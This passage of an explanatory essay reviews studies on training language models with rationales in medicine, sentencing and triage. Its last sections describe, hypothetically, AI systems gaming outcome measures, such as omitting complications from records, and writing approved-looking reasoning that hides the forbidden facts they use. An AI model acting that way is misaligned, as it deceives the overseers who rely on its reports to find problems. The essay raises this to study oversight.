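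New reports probably helped more because they described new patients, while the highlights, about 14 words long on average, repeated parts of reports the model already had. The comparison holds the number of examples constant but not the work, and highlighting a phrase may take less time than labeling a new report. Metzner and colleagues still advise labeling more reports if the goal is accuracy.

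### Written explanations in medicine

Doctors' published explanations are more detailed than highlights. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 14,489 diagnostic cases from medical journals, along with the doctors' reasons for accepting one diagnosis and rejecting others. Wu and colleagues trained three small language models on this reasoning. One, Llama-3.1-8B, went from 16 to 28 percent correct on its first attempt at new cases. But the training also showed the models thousands of correct diagnoses, and they did not train a model on the diagnoses alone, so we can't tell how much the reasoning contributed.

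*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to give only an answer with models trained to write an explanation first. The models read a person's medical history and predicted whether dementia would appear in the records within five years, which is an outcome target. Another language model wrote the explanations used in training. Across 504 combinations of settings, the answer-only models had an average AUC of 0.734, while those that explained first averaged about 0.60.

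The explanations weren't obviously bad. A clinical expert judged a sample of them medically accurate and faithful to the records. Su and colleagues then changed the order, so that the model learned to give its answer first and the same explanation afterward:

| What the model learned to write | AUC, Qwen2.5-7B | AUC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Explanation, then answer | 0.738 | 0.676 |
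| Answer, then explanation | 0.814 | 0.788 |

This is probably because the model that wrote the explanations was told who would develop dementia, so it could pick out facts that fitted the outcome, such as a stroke or a depressive episode. Many people who never develop dementia have similar histories. A model that has to explain before it predicts can easily produce a convincing case for the wrong answer and then predict that answer.

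Su and colleagues raised an untrained model's AUC from 0.563 to 0.648 by putting five worked examples with the same style of explanation in its prompt. But those examples also included patient histories and final probabilities, and the researchers did not test the examples without the explanations.

Long explanations can also make a model less accurate. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, trained models on tasks such as classifying a text's topic. Their smallest model averaged 73.4 on five tasks when it learned only the answers, 61.3 when it learned to write a machine-generated explanation before the answer, and 68.1 when the explanation came after. Standard training weights every word equally, so a one-word answer has much less influence than a long explanation. When Shi and colleagues scored answers and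 explanations separately and gave both full weight, the average rose to 77.0.

Explanations written without hindsight may work better. In *MERLIN-DDx*, Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026) had language models reason from the notes available when patients arrived at a hospital. A program kept the reasoning only if its conclusions came close enough to a medical reference site or to the diagnosis codes that the hospital later recorded. Frick and colleagues then trained models of four sizes to predict those codes, using either the reasoning and the codes or the codes alone. In the table, "all codes equal" averages the F1 scores of the individual codes, so a rare diagnosis counts as much as a common one. "Pooled" counts every individual diagnosis equally, so common ones affect the score more.

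| Model size | All codes equal, codes only | All codes equal, with reasoning | Pooled, codes only | Pooled, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.5 | 10.4 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| 8 billion | 11.3 | 13.0 | 44.1 | 39.8 |
| 14 billion | 14.5 | 18.2 | 47.0 | 48.8 |
| 32 billion | 16.6 | 20.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 |

Reasoning helped at every size when all codes counted equally, and at three of the four sizes on the pooled measure. Most of the gain came from the less common diagnoses, for which the models had few examples to learn from. More data could have a similar effect. A conventional classifier trained on 50 to 80 times as many admissions scored 25.5 when all codes counted equally, but only 29.3 on the pooled measure because it listed too many diagnoses.

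Stricter filtering made the 8-billion-parameter model better at predicting rare codes, but clinicians who didn't know which explanations had passed the filter rated the accepted ones no higher than the rejected ones. The filter evidently selected for conclusions that matched the record, and the clinicians did not recognize what helped the model as better reasoning.

The dementia and hospital studies also differ in what they predict. A discharge code records a doctor's conclusion about an illness the patient already has, and the admission notes may contain much of the evidence for it. Predicting dementia five years ahead means combining many weak cues, so a short explanation that cites only a few is likely to leave out useful information.

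### Reasons in sentencing

Chinese courts publish enough criminal judgments for developers to reward a model for the steps toward a prison sentence as well as for the sentence itself. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud case in which a man in Hunan cheated someone out of 50,000 yuan. Local guidelines class that amount as "huge", which carries three to ten years in prison. He had confessed and compensated the victim, who forgave him, so the judge gave him three years.

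Chen and colleagues trained a model to list such factors, look up the relevant rules and predict the sentence. They rewarded one version only for placing the sentence in the correct range. The other version also earned a smaller reward when a second language model judged that the facts supported its list of factors. At the last checkpoint compared, the version with both rewards was right in 38.4 percent of 1,698 cases, compared with 36.2 percent for the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the version with both rewards was also ahead at every earlier checkpoint after training began.

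The additional reward is for finding the factors a lawyer would notice, not for how much weight the model gives them. It also depends on grading by a language model, whose scores correlated at 0.59 with those of legal experts. The experts' scores correlated at 0.64 with one another.

Other studies check or reward more of the reasoning. *LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had a model verify and correct each reasoning step in Hong Kong cases, and agreement with the courts rose from 72.4 to 80.3 percent. *JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to go through the facts, statute, charge and sentence in that order. It rewarded correct results, complete reasoning and consistency between the steps, and reports more accurate predictions than with ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

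All these results measure agreement with the courts. An appeal court might find that a sentence the model "correctly" predicted was too harsh.

### Prompts based on how people decide

Asking a model to reason as people do takes fewer resources than training it. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested ten ChatGPT models on 45 symptom descriptions that real patients had posted online. The models had to choose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's visit and self-care. Two physicians had agreed on the right answer for each case.

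With one prompt, based on Gary Klein's recognition-primed model of expert decisions, the AI had to check whether the case resembled a typical one, recall the usual decision, imagine carrying it out, and change it if it wouldn't work. With another, it had to form an interpretation, look for facts that didn't fit, and revise the interpretation if necessary. Average accuracy was 67.6 percent with the first prompt and 66.7 percent with the second, compared with 63.3 percent with a prompt for the answer alone.

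The default prompt did not ask for reasoning, so some of the gain may come from reasoning of any kind. Kopka and Feufel point out that models that already reason before answering also improved. OpenAI's o3, for example, rose from 70.7 percent to 75.1 percent with one strategy and 76.2 percent with the other. This makes the human strategies a more likely cause, but a prompt that asked only for careful reasoning would have been a better comparison. Neither strategy helped the two versions of GPT-5.2, the newest models in the study.

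The improvement looks less impressive when compared with the base rate. Thirty of the 45 cases called for an ordinary doctor's visit, so an AI that gave this advice to everyone would have been right 66.7 percent of the time. The prompts helped mostly by making the models less cautious. In the 13 self-care cases, the share of correct advice rose from 13 percent to 30 and 25 percent. That could save people unnecessary appointments, but only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, too few to show whether the less cautious advice is safe.

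Adding people's own explanations to a prompt can also be unreliable. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) reports that human-written rationales improved one model's F1 score by 18 percent and lowered another's by 24 percent. Rationales written by a language model helped more consistently.

### Reasons for wanting reasons

A developer may need an AI to give reasons even if they don't make it more accurate. People can't challenge a decision effectively if they don't know what it was based on. Article 45 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the European Court of Human Rights to give reasons for its judgments, and US law entitles people who are refused credit to learn the specific reasons. Wu and colleagues note that doctors must also explain their thinking so that patients can give informed consent and colleagues can take over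 their care.

These duties require the actual reasons, and an AI trained to write what an expert would write may not give them. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 reached the correct diagnosis for incorrect reasons in up to a third of cases. Su and colleagues' models predicted dementia best when they answered before explaining, but an explanation written after the answer can't have produced it. An explanation written first may not be the real reason either, because the model may already favor an answer and write to justify it.

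A developer can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions and seeing whether the decision changes. Alternatively, the developer can use a formula with a few visible weights, which can show the true reasons for its decisions without imitating any expert's reasoning.

Preventing discrimination is another reason to care about how an AI reaches its decisions, since an accurate AI can still rely on information the law forbids it to use. Matching an expert is a poor safeguard, because the expert may be prejudiced too. The AI's explanations can also hide the problem. For example, a language model's explanation of a loan decision can omit the applicant's age even when age affected the decision. Removing the forbidden information isn't always enough either, because a zip code can stand in for race. Developers have to compare decisions on applications that differ only in the forbidden information,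 and examine what else could stand in for it.

Some outcomes also arrive too late to train on. In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought argue that developers should build AI systems out of steps that people can understand and check, instead of training them only on final results. An AI that advises on a policy for 2050 can't learn from what happens in 2050, but people can check its sources and calculations today. Stuhlmüller and Byun also worry that a powerful system trained on outcomes will learn to exploit the way those outcomes are measured. For example, a hospital AI rewarded for fewer recorded complications could learn to leave complications out of the record. Someone checking each step might notice the omissions.

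This argument is strong where people can recognize a good step, as the human labelers of mathematical solutions usually could, but weaker where experts share a mistaken belief. The psychiatrists who expected suspicious patients to become violent would probably have approved of an AI that made the same mistake. When the outcome is decades away, nobody can discover such a mistake directly, but a developer can test the reviewers on similar questions whose answers come sooner, to see whether the steps they approve of lead to better predictions.

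AI systems can also exploit measures of reasoning. Kang and colleagues reward a model for including each of the four steps and, up to a limit, for writing more about each one. They also reward it more when its recommended sentence is close to the usual one for the charge, so a model earns less for correctly recommending an unusual sentence. They describe their rewards as imperfect substitutes for legal reasoning, although the scores correlated with experts' ratings at 0.64 to 0.72.

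If a developer rewards reasoning that reviewers approve of, the AI learns to write whatever wins their approval. An AI that relies on a forbidden fact may stop using it, or it may keep using it and stop mentioning it. The reasoning would look better to reviewers in both cases, but in the second they would lose the evidence they need to find the problem. A developer can reduce this risk by rewarding only the answers and keeping the written reasoning for inspection, though that reasoning might then be less tidy and harder for a patient or a judge to follow.
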